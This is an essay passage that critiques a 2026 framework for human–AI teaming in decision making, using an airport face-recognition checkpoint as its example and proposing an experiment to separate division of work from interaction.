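In February 2026, Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University and seven colleagues published *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, an attempt to explain when complementarity occurs. Their framework is based on an idea from research on collective intelligence, that a group needs reasoning, memory and attention to think well. For each of these functions, it describes what AI does well, what people do well, and how to combine the two.

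| Function | The AI's part | The people's part | A possible use at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Keep track of goals, point out inconsistencies, argue the opposite case | Set the goals, weigh values, answer for the decision | The system asks why the officer approved a doubtful face |
| Memory | Store past cases and retrieve them, record who knows what | Check that the information is still true, add experience | The system recalls that low sun spoiled pictures on this lane last week |
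| Attention | Watch everything constantly and rank what needs a look | Take the ambiguous and unfamiliar cases | The system clears easy matches and passes the others to the officer |

A fourth element, which Gonzalez and colleagues call meta-coordination, covers who has authority over what, and when a case goes to someone else. People design these arrangements, and the AI helps carry them out consistently.

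The framework helps identify what a system lacks. At the present checkpoint, the officer and the machine both do some reasoning, but they have no shared memory. Attention is divided almost backwards, because the officer has to watch a long series of easy cases for the rare hard one, the kind of work that the machine would do under the framework.

But the table does not separate interaction from division of work. The attention row mostly describes a division of work, which could succeed even if the officer and the system never discussed a face. The reasoning row depends on interaction, since an objection is useful only if the officer responds to it. The memory row can involve either. If a checkpoint adopted all three and improved, its managers would not know which had helped, and conversation takes by far the most of officers' time.

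Some of the evidence for the framework is also weaker than Gonzalez and colleagues suggest. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis to support their claim that teams do best when people question the AI's recommendations, but that analysis did not test questioning. They describe classification and diagnosis as a "sweet spot" for combining people and AI, but these are decision tasks, where the analysis found losses on average. For the claim that doctors trained to question AI do better than either party alone, they cite a study whose title concerns patients' evaluations. Questioning may well help, and the results on conversation offer some support for this. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes.

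An experiment could test the two parts of the framework separately. In one group of lanes, the system would clear the easy matches and pass the rest to an officer, who could not question it. In a second, the officer would see every face and could question the system. A third group would have both arrangements, and a fourth would have neither. The system would also judge every face alone, in the background, as a baseline that most recent experiments lack. If the first group were as accurate as the third, the airport could get the extra accuracy without a team.
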